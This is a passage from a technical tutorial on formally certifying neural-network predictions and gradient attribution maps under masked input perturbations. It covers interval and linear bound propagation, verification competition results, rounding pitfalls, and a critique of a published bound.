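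The number of masked features also limits how complicated the margin can be. In a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs, each ReLU switches on or off at most once as a single masked feature varies. The margin therefore has at most 1,001 straight pieces, and a program can check each one. With two masked features, the limit is 500,501 pieces. With 16, it is about 4 × 10³⁴, so even a 4 × 4 region is too large for this approach. Deeper networks can have many more pieces.

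### Reading a failed certificate

A floor below zero may mean that the prediction is unsafe or only that the floor is loose. For the two-input network at ε = 2.5, IBP gives a floor of −0.5, although the margin never falls below 1.5. The linear model from the first section, with margin x₁ + 5x₂, also gets a floor of −0.5 at x = (1, 0) with ε = 0.3. Here the floor is exact, because the permitted input (1, −0.3) has that margin.

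An attack search can prove the unsafe case by finding such an input. If it finds none, safety remains undecided, and the next step is a tighter method or more splitting. In an example from Gowal and colleagues, projected gradient descent failed to change the network's prediction for an image of an eight, using 200 steps from each of 10 random starts. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network classify the image as a two.

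The competition tests for this weakness with SoundnessBench, a set of 60 tasks, some of which contain counterexamples that gradient-based attacks struggle to find. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that runs projected gradient descent and then CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting, found no counterexamples. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound to optimised linear relaxation, found 45.

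In the main part of the competition, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and proved 1,982 properties. Attacks alone can therefore expose many unsafe predictions, but proofs depend much more on splitting. The gap in proofs is somewhat exaggerated, because the designers of several benchmarks removed tasks that plain CROWN could prove.

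### What current verifiers can handle

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues wrote that an exact solver could take several hours to find the smallest harmful change for a network with 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs. The competition still uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks of this size. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved many of the yes-or-no problems on them in around two seconds.

The contest has grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main track had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in 2025. The 2026 edition had 11 teams and 24 benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks.

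The benchmark closest to masked certification uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The benchmark's 18 tasks allow changes to anywhere from one randomly chosen pixel to all 150,528 input values, so the tasks that let only a few pixels change use masked perturbation sets. The winning verifier proved all 18, and the next three proved 15 or 16.

However, a network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers in the competition have fewer than 80,000 parameters, and each pixel may change by only 1/255, a single grey level. Yet α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 tasks within the limit of 100 seconds per task. The benchmark's designers had filtered out the easy cases, but they had also shrunk the transformers to make verification feasible.

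Even networks trained specifically for certification can be hard to certify. Ladner and colleagues report 60,000 tasks on six such networks, with permitted changes of 1/255 to 8/255 for every pixel. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per task, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 tasks, including 14.33% of those on the worst network. Removing the X-ray token described in the last section would change a few pixels by about 217 grey levels, so we can infer little about such a case from success with small changes to every pixel.

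### Rounding and faulty verifiers

All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two programs can therefore compute different margins from the same weights and input if they add the terms in different orders.

The verifier's own calculations also involve rounding. If a lower limit is really −0.000001, rounding may lead the verifier to report 0.000001 and certify an unsafe prediction. The usual protection is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, has a mode for ordinary processors that accounts for rounding.

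Rounding also complicates judging counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that violated the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property while another "disproved" it with an input just outside the permitted set, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the limits exactly. If the recomputed output qualifies only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points but no longer counts against a verifier that claims a proof.

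Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. The organisers recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for 8 of the 13 entrants, including one case for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT. These counts can include invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded cases, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

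False proofs are hard to detect when the correct answers are unknown. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, 77 more than the winner. No other entrant produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the benchmark's designers had already removed tasks in which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. In the longer term, the organisers want to require verifiers to produce proofs that separate programs can check.

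## Certifying the attribution map

A positive lower bound on the margin does not limit the input gradient, so an attribution certificate needs its own calculation. A program normally computes a gradient by running forward through the network to find the value of every unit, then backward from the output to find how strongly each value affects the output. Wicker and colleagues replace the numbers in both passes with ranges. If each range contains every value that a permitted input can produce, the backward pass gives lower and upper bounds on every entry of the gradient, valid throughout B(x).

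### Running the intervals backward

Layer k of the network multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights W_k and adds offsets, which gives a list of numbers z_k. An activation σ then turns z_k into the layer's outputs, except in the last layer, K, which has no activation. Let d_k be the derivatives of the chosen output with respect to z_k. By the chain rule,

d_(k−1) = σ′(z_(k−1)) ⊙ (W_kᵀ d_k)

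and finally ∇f(x) = W₁ᵀ d₁. (The ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places.)

The forward pass is ordinary IBP, which gives a range for every z_k. If the map is the gradient of a class score, the backward pass starts from a fixed vector with a 1 for that class and 0s elsewhere. Wicker and colleagues also allow the map to be the gradient of the training loss. The derivatives of the loss depend on the scores, so d_K is then a range.

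Multiplication by the weights follows the same rule as in the forward pass, with W_kᵀ in place of W_k. The next step multiplies by the activation's derivative, which for a ReLU is 0 if the unit's input is negative throughout B(x) and 1 if it is positive throughout. If the input can take either sign, the derivative is bounded by the interval [0, 1], and multiplying by it turns a range [p, q] into [min(0, p), max(0, q)]. This interval also covers an input of exactly zero, where the ReLU has a kink and programs differ in the derivative they return.

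A sigmoid's derivative is 1/4 at zero and falls on both sides. Its upper limit is therefore 1/4 if the unit's range contains zero, and its lower limit is the value at the end of the range farther from zero.

In these steps, the weights are fixed numbers. Some calculations multiply two matrices that both have ranges, for example when the certificate must also cover small changes to the weights. Let A and B be the midpoints and R and S the half-widths. Any permitted pair can be written as A + E and B + F, where the entries of E and F are no larger than those of R and S. Their product is AB + AF + EB + EF, so it differs from AB by at most

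|A|S + R|B| + RS

in each entry. This formula can be loose. If two numbers both lie between 1 and 3, it gives 4 ± 5, or [−1, 9], but their product is never below 1. (Wicker and colleagues describe the formula as exact unless exactly one of the ranges is centred at zero, which this example contradicts.) Trying all four combinations of endpoints gives the exact range for two numbers, but they consider that harder to use in training.

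The whole method takes about as much computation as four forward passes. Any ReLU that receives nothing from the masked region has a known derivative of 0 or 1.

### The two-input network

In the example network, the two ReLUs contribute (1, 1/2) and (1, −1/2) to the gradient, each multiplied by that ReLU's derivative. At x = (1, 0) with x₂ masked, the method gives these results:

| Radius ε | Each ReLU's derivative | Limits on the x₁ entry | Values that occur | Limits on the x₂ entry | Values that occur |
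|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 exactly | 2 | 0 exactly | 0 |
| 2.5 | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | 1, 2 | [−0.5, 0.5] | −0.5, 0, 0.5 |

At ε = 1 neither unit can switch, so the gradient is exactly (2, 0) and the attribution certificate holds with τ = 0. The same is true for every radius below 2.

At ε = 2.5 the limits on the x₂ entry are as tight as possible, because x₂ = 2.5 gives 0.5 and x₂ = −2.5 gives −0.5. The lower limit of 0 on the x₁ entry is loose, because both units would have to be off to reach it, and x₂ cannot be below −2 and above 2 at once. As in the forward pass, this happens because the interval for each unit is computed separately, even though both units depend on the same x₂.

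CROWN certified this network's prediction at every radius. Beyond radius 2, however, the gradient can change from (2, 0) to (1, 0.5), a Euclidean distance of about 1.12, so no method can certify the attribution at those radii with τ smaller than this distance.

Training for certified predictions can still help certify attributions. On PneumoniaMNIST, Wicker and colleagues trained with Gowal and colleagues' method, which uses interval bounds on the class scores. The average gap between the certified gradient limits was 0.026, compared with 10.199 after ordinary training, but this was still about two orders of magnitude larger than after training on the gradient limits themselves.

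### Why core attributions can still move

The attributions of core features can change even if the gradient in the masked region is always zero. For example, let f = x₁x₂, with x₁ = 0 and x₂ masked. The derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, so both this derivative and the output are zero throughout the masked perturbation set. But the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, so the core feature's attribution goes from −1 to 1 as x₂ does.

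For a smooth model, we can prevent this by limiting the mixed second derivatives ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, which measure how fast the attribution of feature i changes with feature j. The attribution of a core feature i changes by at most

ε × (sum over masked j of mⱼ × max |∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ|),

where each maximum is taken over B(x). For x₁x₂ the mixed derivative is 1, so the limit is ε, and the model reaches it.

ReLU networks need a different condition. They are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero except at the kinks, where they don't exist. In the function max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₂), for example, the two terms cancel at x₁ = 0. The output is then zero for every x₂, and the x₂ gradient is zero except at the kink. Yet the x₁ gradient is 0 when x₂ is negative and 1 when x₂ is positive.

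The attribution changes only when units switch between active and inactive. In a network with one hidden layer, a unit with weight w on core feature i and weight v on the output adds vw to that feature's gradient when it is active. The feature's attribution therefore changes by at most the sum of |vw| over all units that can switch. Only units connected to both core and masked features can cause a change, because a unit connected only to core features never switches and one connected only to masked features has w = 0. In deeper networks, a switch in a later layer also changes how much earlier units contribute to the gradient, and the backward intervals account for this.

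A method that uses only derivatives at the original input can miss these switches. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) estimates the largest change in a map with a first-order Taylor series, which assumes the map keeps changing at the rate it has at the original input. For the gradient of the two-input network, that rate is zero at x, so the estimated change is zero at every radius, although the map moves by 1.12 once x₂ passes 2.

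Ghitu and colleagues argue that if their certified bound is small enough, changes to the masked region affect neither the prediction nor the input gradient. But their training objective bounds only the masked entries of the gradient, and the two functions above show that the core entries can still change. Certifying the core attributions also requires bounds on how the core entries change as the masked features vary. The backward pass already computes these bounds, so using them adds almost no computation.

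### Reading the gradient fragility

Ghitu and colleagues summarise the intervals in one number, the gradient fragility κ, which is the average width of the intervals for the masked entries. For the two-input network, κ is 0 at ε = 1 and 1 at ε = 2.5.

A small κ guarantees that the gradient is stable on average, but a large κ may come from loose intervals rather than an unstable gradient. The average can also hide a large gap at a single pixel. In a 16-pixel swatch with κ = 0.1, one pixel could have a gap of 1.6 while the others have none.

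κ measures how much the gradient varies, not how much the model relies on the masked region. The linear model x₁ + 5x₂ has κ = 0 at any radius, although it relies heavily on the masked x₂. κ also depends on the scale of the output, so dividing all class scores by 100 divides κ by 100 without changing any prediction.

Ghitu and colleagues also compute κ for the core region and divide the masked value by the core value. They take a low ratio, together with a small masked value, as a sign that the network prioritizes core features. But they invert the mask to compute the core value, so the core features vary while the masked ones stay fixed. The core value therefore doesn't measure how changes in the masked region affect the core attributions. For x₁x₂ at x₁ = 0, both values of κ are zero, yet the x₁ entry covers a range of width 2ε as x₂ varies. Averaging the gap over the core entries while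 the masked features vary would detect this.

### What the intervals can prove

Suppose the gradient entry for feature i lies between Lᵢ and Uᵢ throughout B(x). Its magnitude is then at most the larger of |Lᵢ| and |Uᵢ|. It is at least the smaller of the two if the interval excludes zero, and otherwise the lower limit is 0. Several useful claims follow:

- The sign of an entry is fixed if Lᵢ > 0 or Uᵢ < 0.
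- Feature i always ranks above feature j if the lowest possible magnitude for i exceeds the highest possible magnitude for j.
- The set of the k most important features is fixed if the lowest possible magnitude within the set exceeds the highest possible magnitude outside it. The order within the set may still change.
- Entry i moves by at most the larger of Uᵢ − aᵢ(x) and aᵢ(x) − Lᵢ. Squaring these numbers, adding them and taking the square root gives a limit on the Euclidean distance.

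For the two-input network at ε = 2.5, the distance limit is √(2² + 0.5²), or about 2.06, while the true maximum is 1.12. The ranking can't be certified because the magnitude ranges overlap (0 to 2 for x₁ and 0 to 0.5 for x₂), even though x₁ always ranks first.

A fixed sign can be informative in itself. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used the Adult data set, where the task is to predict a person's income level. The researchers let one feature vary over its full range in the data and held the others fixed, which amounts to a mask with a single 1. If the gradient for that feature is positive throughout, the score for high income always increases with the feature. Their method proved this for weekly working hours in 98 of 100 test cases, for education in 58 and for age in 40.

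Wicker and colleagues also certify a weaker claim, that no permitted input can make the map resemble a chosen target. For each feature, they take the value between Lᵢ and Uᵢ that is closest to the target's value. If the resulting map is too far from the target, the claim holds. The attribution map may still change a lot in other ways.

### Tests on finance, digits and medical images

Wicker and colleagues tested their method without masks, so every feature could vary. They compared ordinary training and several earlier defences with a training method whose loss includes the sum of the gaps between the certified gradient limits.

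The attacker tried to push gender into the five most important features on Adult and on German Credit, where the task is to predict credit ratings. Ordinary networks were vulnerable on Adult. Networks were generally harder to fool on German Credit, but on both data sets only those trained on the gradient limits were certified.

The experiments on handwritten digits used 20 target maps, each with a bright 5 × 5 square near a corner. A map counted as matching a target if the mean squared difference between them was at most 0.04. Fully connected networks trained with the new method could be certified at a radius of 1. Because pixels range from 0 to 1, this meant that no image could make the map match any of the targets. However, test accuracy fell by about 2% for every 0.01 added to the radius used in training.

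On the medical images, they trained small convolutional networks with a radius of 0.01 and tested them at 0.025. Accuracy fell by 5% on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, and by 3% on PneumoniaMNIST. Again, only the new method gave a substantial number of certificates. The largest drop in accuracy was 20%, while the share of certified images rose from 0% to 73%. The paper's text reports this drop for BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images, but a figure caption appears to report it for DermaMNIST.

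At smaller radii, an earlier defence that simply penalised the size of the gradient at randomly changed inputs also led to some certificates, though far fewer.

The method worked on convolutional networks with more than half a million parameters, but it doesn't cover the common pooling and batch normalisation layers. Wicker and colleagues could not scale it to networks such as VGG-16 because the intervals become too loose. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), discussed in a later section, certifies maps using random noise instead.

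### Tighter limits on the gradient

Branch and bound also works for gradients. For the two-input network at ε = 2.5, a single split on the first unit is enough:

- If x₂ ≥ −2, the first unit is on and the second may switch. The x₁ entry lies in [1, 2] and the x₂ entry in [0, 0.5].
- If x₂ ≤ −2, the first unit is off and the second is on, so the gradient is (1, −0.5).

The x₁ entry therefore always lies in [1, 2] and the x₂ entry in [−0.5, 0.5]. These bounds prove that x₁ ranks first and lower the distance limit from 2.06 to the true maximum of 1.12.

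Shi and colleagues combine such splits with linear relaxation of the backward pass. Suppose the derivative J that reaches a ReLU from later layers lies between −1.5 and 1.5, and the ReLU can be active or inactive. Interval arithmetic bounds the product of J and the ReLU's derivative between −1.5 and 1.5. Linear relaxation bounds it between (J − 1.5)/2 and (J + 1.5)/2. These bounds are half as far apart, and they keep J as a variable, so it can still cancel against other terms. Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of linear bounds is tighter.

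They used this to bound the sum of the absolute gradient entries, using the class score with the largest sum. The table gives averages over 100 test images. RecurJac, an older method, uses interval bounds where the linear version uses sloping lines. The simplest method multiplies together one number from each layer.

| Network | One number per layer | RecurJac | Linear relaxation | With branch and bound |
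|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 3 fully connected layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 397 |
| MNIST digits, 4-layer convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 5,459 |
| CIFAR-10, 6-layer convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | not run |
| TinyImageNet, 6-layer convolutional | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | not run |

The improvement is large, but a bound of a million on the total gradient is still too loose to constrain an attribution map much. Every pixel could vary in these tests, so the bounds should be tighter when only a small mask can vary. Splitting helped much less on the convolutional network for digits than on the fully connected one, at least within the 60-second time limit.

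More recent work comes from control engineering, where proofs that a controller is safe or stable often need bounds on gradients. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) derives linear upper and lower bounds on the derivatives of sigmoid and tanh, so that CROWN can bound the gradients of smooth networks.

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, bound each gradient entry between two linear functions of the input. They presented this as a tighter alternative to the intervals of Wicker and colleagues. The main difficulty is that the chain rule multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. They use the McCormick relaxation, which starts from a simple fact: if a ≥ a_L and b ≥ b_L, then (a − a_L)(b − b_L) ≥ 0. Rearranging gives

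ab ≥ a_L b + b_L a − a_L b_L.

For two numbers a and b between 1 and 3, the McCormick limit is ab ≥ a + b − 1, so the product is at least 1. The interval matrix formula gave a lower limit of −1. The McCormick limit also keeps a and b in the formula, so dependence on a shared feature can cancel later. The method divides the input region into smaller pieces to tighten the limits further. This suits control systems with few inputs, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly with the number of masked pixels.

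### Other attribution maps

Some tools multiply each gradient entry by the feature's value. A core feature's value is fixed, so the multiplication only rescales the interval. A masked feature's value varies, so the map can change even if the gradient is constant. In the linear model x₁ + 5x₂, with x₂ masked, the x₂ entry of this map is 5x₂. As x₂ varies within ε of 0, the entry ranges from −5ε to 5ε, while the gradient stays at 5.

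Integrated gradients, another common method, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input, such as a black image, to x. It then multiplies each feature's average by the difference between the feature's values in x and in the baseline. When x changes, so does the path. At a fraction t of the way from the baseline, a masked feature i can differ by up to tεmᵢ from its value on the original path. Most of the path usually lies outside B(x), so gradient bounds for B(x) aren't enough. One solution is to cut the path into short pieces, bound the gradient over a box around each piece and average the bounds.

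*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) analyses how a variant of this method responds when the path changes. The analysis drops second-order terms in the size of the change, so it describes sensitivity to very small changes and does not certify the map over a whole box.

The two-input network shows why each map needs its own certificate. At x₂ = 2.5 the gradient is (1, 0.5), so x₁ ranks first. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) both give (1, 1.25), which ranks x₂ first, although both gave (2, 0) at the original input. The certificate that x₁ always ranks first therefore holds for the gradient but not for the other two maps.

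Programs usually rescale a map before displaying it, for example to pixel values from 0 to 255. Joo, Jeong and colleagues show in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (2023) that the distance between two gradients does not account for this rescaling. Multiplying the last layer of a network by 0.01 divides the distance by 100, but the rescaled maps and the predictions stay the same. A network can therefore meet any limit τ > 0 without its displayed map becoming more stable.

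They propose comparing the directions of the gradients instead, and derive an upper bound on the change in direction that grows with the size of the second derivatives and shrinks as the gradient gets larger. Their bound assumes a twice differentiable network and leaves the higher-order terms unspecified, so it isn't a numerical certificate. Gradient intervals can provide one. If the gradient moves by at most ρ, and ρ is less than its original length ‖a(x)‖, its direction changes by at most arcsin(ρ/‖a(x)‖). For the two-input network at ε = 2.5, the original length is 2. The plain intervals give ρ = 2.06, which exceeds this length, so they don't bound the change in direction. After the split, ρ = 1.12 and the direction changes by at most 34°, compared with a true maximum of about 27°.

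For methods that remove features and observe the output, *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) assumes a limit on how fast the model's output can change, whereas gradient maps need a limit on how fast the gradient changes. The two-input network's output has a limited rate of change everywhere, even where its gradient jumps.

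## What a bound on the masked gradient proves about the prediction

The masked gradient bound δ* limits how steeply an output can change with the masked features anywhere in the masked perturbation set, so it also limits the total change over a given distance. The gradient intervals from the backward pass can therefore certify the prediction as well as the attribution map, sometimes at radii where IBP on the output fails.

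### From slope to change in output

Take any permitted input x′ = x + m⊙ξ and move towards it from x in a straight line. A fraction t of the way along, the input is x + t(m⊙ξ). Every masked feature is still within its limit, so the whole segment lies inside B(x) and δ* applies at each point on it. By the chain rule, the output changes with t at the rate

∇f(x + t(m⊙ξ)) · (m⊙ξ) = (m⊙∇f(x + t(m⊙ξ))) · ξ,

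where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Integrating this rate gives the total change:

f(x′) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ (m⊙∇f(x + t(m⊙ξ))) · ξ dt

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the dot product of two lists to the product of their Euclidean lengths. The masked gradient is never longer than δ*, so

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ*‖ξ‖.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, used this argument to certify predictions when every feature may change, and noted that the bound is exact for linear classifiers. For example, with x₂ masked, it guarantees that the margin x₁ + 5x₂ at x = (1, 0) stays at least 1 − 5ε. This guaranteed value reaches zero at ε = 0.2, where the true margin can also reach zero.

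### Matching the norms

In B(x), each entry of ξ is at most ε in size. If k features are masked, the Euclidean length of ξ is therefore at most ε√k. (Entries of ξ outside the mask have no effect, so we can set them to zero.)

Suppose a token covers 4 × 4 pixels, the margin is 1.5, δ* = 3 and ε = 0.1. Then ‖ξ‖ is at most 0.1 × √16 = 0.4, so the margin falls by at most 1.2 and the prediction holds. Removing the token from the X-ray in the earlier example required ε = 0.85. At that radius ‖ξ‖ can reach 3.4, so certifying the prediction requires δ* below about 0.44. For a token of 20 × 20 pixels at the same ε, δ* would have to be below about 0.09.

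The guarantee also holds for other measures of the gradient, provided that ξ is measured in a matching way. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) states it for a family of matching pairs of measures. The table compares three of these pairs for 16 masked pixels and ε = 0.1, using two constant gradients that both have Euclidean length 3.

| Measure of the gradient | Largest matching measure of ξ | Limit if one pixel has slope 3 and the rest 0 | Limit if all 16 pixels have slope 0.75 |
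|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute entries | ε = 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Euclidean length | ε√k = 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Largest absolute entry | εk = 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

For a box, the sum of absolute entries never gives a worse limit than the other two. So if the backward pass has already produced limits Lᵢ and Uᵢ for each gradient entry, the best choice is to multiply the larger of |Lᵢ| and |Uᵢ| by mᵢε for each feature and add the results.

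With a soft mask, the mask entry should multiply either the gradient or the change ξ, but not both. Suppose a pixel has a mask entry of 0.5, the output's slope with respect to that pixel is 4, and ξ = 1. The pixel moves by 0.5 and the output changes by 2. The masked gradient is 2, so multiplying it by ξ gives the correct change. Multiplying it by the 0.5 that the pixel moved applies the mask twice and gives 1, which is too small.

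### Comparing the change with the margin

The prediction depends on differences between class scores. Let g_j = f_c − f_j be the predicted class's lead over a rival j, and let δ_j* be the masked gradient bound for this lead. The prediction holds throughout B(x) if

g_j(x) > δ_j* ε√k for every rival j.

A gradient bound for some other output needs converting first:

- If the bounds apply to the class scores separately, the bound for the lead is their sum. As with IBP, treating the two scores separately can be wasteful.
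- If a single number L limits how fast the whole list of scores can move in Euclidean distance, the lead changes at most √2 times as fast. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) accordingly gives the certified radius as the margin divided by L√2.
- If the bound applies to the cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of a class's probability), compute the loss for the predicted class. A loss below ln 2, or about 0.693, means a probability above one half, so no rival can be ahead. The prediction therefore holds if the loss at x plus δ*ε√k is below 0.693.

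A large margin alone is not evidence of robustness. Multiplying all the scores by 100 makes both the margin and δ* 100 times larger, so the certified radius stays the same.

### The two-input network again

For the two-input network, f is already the margin, and only x₂ is masked, so √k = 1. The backward pass showed that the x₂ gradient is zero at ε = 1 and lies between −0.5 and 0.5 at ε = 2.5. The limits at ε = 4 are the same as at 2.5. Starting from f(x) = 1.5, this gives:

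| Radius ε | δ* | Floor from the gradient, 1.5 − δ*ε | Floor from IBP on the output | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The gradient bound certifies the prediction at ε = 2.5, where IBP fails. It starts from the exact output at x and loses precision only in bounding the slope, whereas IBP loses precision as soon as the units' ranges have any width. At ε = 4, CROWN certifies the prediction, but the gradient bound and IBP do not.

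IBP can also give a tighter lower bound than the gradient method. For the margin 0.2 + max(0, x₂) at x₂ = −0.5 with ε = 1, IBP gives the true minimum, 0.2. The gradient method gives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, because the slope can be anything from 0 to 1. Both bounds are valid, so a verifier can compute both and keep the higher one.

**A gradient bound applies only to the box for which it was computed.** At ε = 1 the two-input network has δ* = 0, and dividing the margin by zero might suggest that the prediction is safe at any distance. Hein and Andriushchenko avoid this error by fixing a radius R, computing the gradient bound for R, and certifying the smaller of R and the margin divided by the bound. They then choose the R that gives the best result. For the two-input network, R = 1 certifies a radius of 1, and R = 4 certifies 1.5/0.5 = 3. (At exactly 3 the floor is zero, so the prediction is certain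 only below that.)

Using a separate gradient bound for each part of the path gives a tighter result. The gradient is zero until |x₂| reaches 2, so only the distance beyond 2 can lower the output. The lower bound on the output becomes 1.5 − 0.5(ε − 2), which is 0.5 at ε = 4. This certifies the prediction at every radius below 5. For larger networks, we can do the same by computing δ* for a series of nested boxes and adding up the change allowed between each box and the next.

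Restricting the bound to a box also matters because a good classifier may be nearly constant within each class but change sharply between classes. A global bound on the slope, which holds for all possible inputs, would have to cover those sharp changes. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than global ones.

Even a local bound may be far above the true largest slope. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, show that under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee for every network an estimate within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size.

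### Proposition 1 and its proof

Ghitu and colleagues give a looser bound in their Proposition 1:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ*‖ε‖(1 + ‖ε‖/2)

For a box, ‖ε‖ has to mean the Euclidean norm of a vector whose entries are all ε. In the example with 16 pixels this is 0.4, so the proposition limits the change to 3 × 0.4 × 1.2 = 1.44, compared with 1.2 from the integral. Using the radius of 0.1 for ‖ε‖ would give a limit of 0.315, which is too small because the gradient with a slope of 0.75 at every pixel has δ* = 3 and changes the output by 1.2.

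Their proof uses a Taylor expansion:

1. They write f(x′) as f(x), plus the gradient at x times the change in the input, plus a remainder.
2. The gradient term is at most δ*‖ε‖.
3. By Taylor's theorem, the remainder is at most M/2 times the squared distance, where M limits the size of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) along the segment. They write the distance without the square, but their final formula includes it.
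4. They say that because the gradient is at most δ*, the Hessian is "trivially" at most δ* too.
5. Adding the two terms gives the proposition.

Step 4 is false in general, because a function can bend sharply without becoming steep if it soon bends back. For example, the function (δ/ω) sin(ωt) has a slope of δ cos(ωt), which never exceeds δ in absolute value, but its second derivative reaches δω. With δ = 0.1 and ω = 1,000, the slope is at most 0.1 and the second derivative reaches 100.

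The dependence on pixel units also shows that something is wrong. If pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, every slope is divided by 255 and every second derivative by 255², so an inequality between the two can be true in one set of units and false in another. The proposition's extra factor also depends on the units. In the 16-pixel example it is 1.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, but on the 0-to-255 scale ‖ε‖ is 102 and the factor is 52. This makes the limit about 43 times larger for the same network and permitted changes. The product δ*‖ξ‖ doesn't have this problem, because the change of units cancels.

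Still, the stated bound is true, because the integral argument gives a limit of δ*‖ε‖ without using the Hessian, and the proposition's bound is that limit multiplied by a number greater than 1. The version of the paper Ghitu and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* keeps the faulty step.

The error does affect another of their arguments. They say that the interval training of Heo and colleagues is suboptimal because it overlooks the higher-order term δ*‖ε‖²/2, which they call "practically non-negligible". But the integral bound has no such term, and interval bounds on the class scores cover every permitted input, however the function curves. The new method may still train better networks, but experiments would have to show that.

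### How smooth the network has to be

Taylor's theorem with a second-order remainder requires second derivatives along the segment. ReLU networks don't have them at their kinks, and the image networks that Ghitu and colleagues trained from scratch all use ReLUs. The two-input network shows how a second-order argument can fail. Its output f rises from 1.5 at x to 1.75 at x₂ = 2.5, even though the slope and second derivative along x₂ are both zero at x, which suggests no change.

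The integral argument only requires that the output be continuous and that integrating its slope give its total change. Weng and colleagues extend the guarantee to ReLU networks by noting that a line segment crosses only finitely many kinks. Between kinks, the function is linear along the segment and changes by at most δ* times the length of that piece. Adding up the pieces gives δ*‖ξ‖ again. A segment could also run along a kink in the core features, where the full gradient doesn't exist. Since the core features stay fixed, we can treat them as constants and use only the derivatives with respect to the masked features.

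Programs can return a wrong slope exactly at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis write the function x as 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, takes a ReLU's slope at zero to be 0 and so returns 2 at x = 0. Writing x as max(0, x) − max(0, −x) gives 0 instead under the same convention. The backward pass uses the interval [0, 1] for a ReLU's slope, which covers both cases and gives limits of 0 and 2. Jordan and Dimakis also prove that for almost all choices of weights, the usual chain rule avoids this problem.

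The bound has to hold along the whole segment, so a zero gradient at x, or at many sampled points, is not enough. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) illustrates this with a network that first rounds its input to fixed levels. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, but the output jumps when the input passes from one level to the next. The integral argument doesn't apply because the function isn't continuous.

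Replacing each jump with a very steep ramp makes the function continuous, but a sampling method will probably still miss the ramps. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 1 and has ten ramps, each 10⁻⁹ wide. Even 512,000 random samples would have about a 99.5% chance of missing them all. A valid δ* has to account for the slope of the ramps, which may make it too large to certify anything.

CLEVER is a robustness score that estimates the smallest change to x that could alter the prediction. Weng and colleagues compute it by sampling gradients near x and extrapolating to the largest one. In one of their tests on Inception-v3, a large image classifier, for 25% of the images an attack succeeded with a change smaller than the score. They report that the differences were fairly small, but a valid certificate would have no such cases.

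For networks with smooth activations, a second-order bound can be useful if someone computes M separately. With a binary mask, and M now limiting only the second derivatives among masked features, the correct version is

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ‖m⊙∇f(x)‖ ‖ξ‖ + (M/2)‖ξ‖².

Suppose the masked gradient at x has length 0.1, M = 2 and ‖ξ‖ = 0.4. The output then changes by at most 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. Using M only to bound the gradient gives δ* = 0.1 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.9 and a limit of 0.36. The second-order bound is tighter because it accounts for the gradient growing only gradually with distance from x.

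Smoothing the kinks doesn't extend this to ReLU networks. Hein and Andriushchenko use the activation log(1 + e^(αz))/α, which approaches the ReLU as α increases. But its second derivative at zero is α/4, so M can grow without limit as the approximation improves.

### A small gradient and an unchanging gradient

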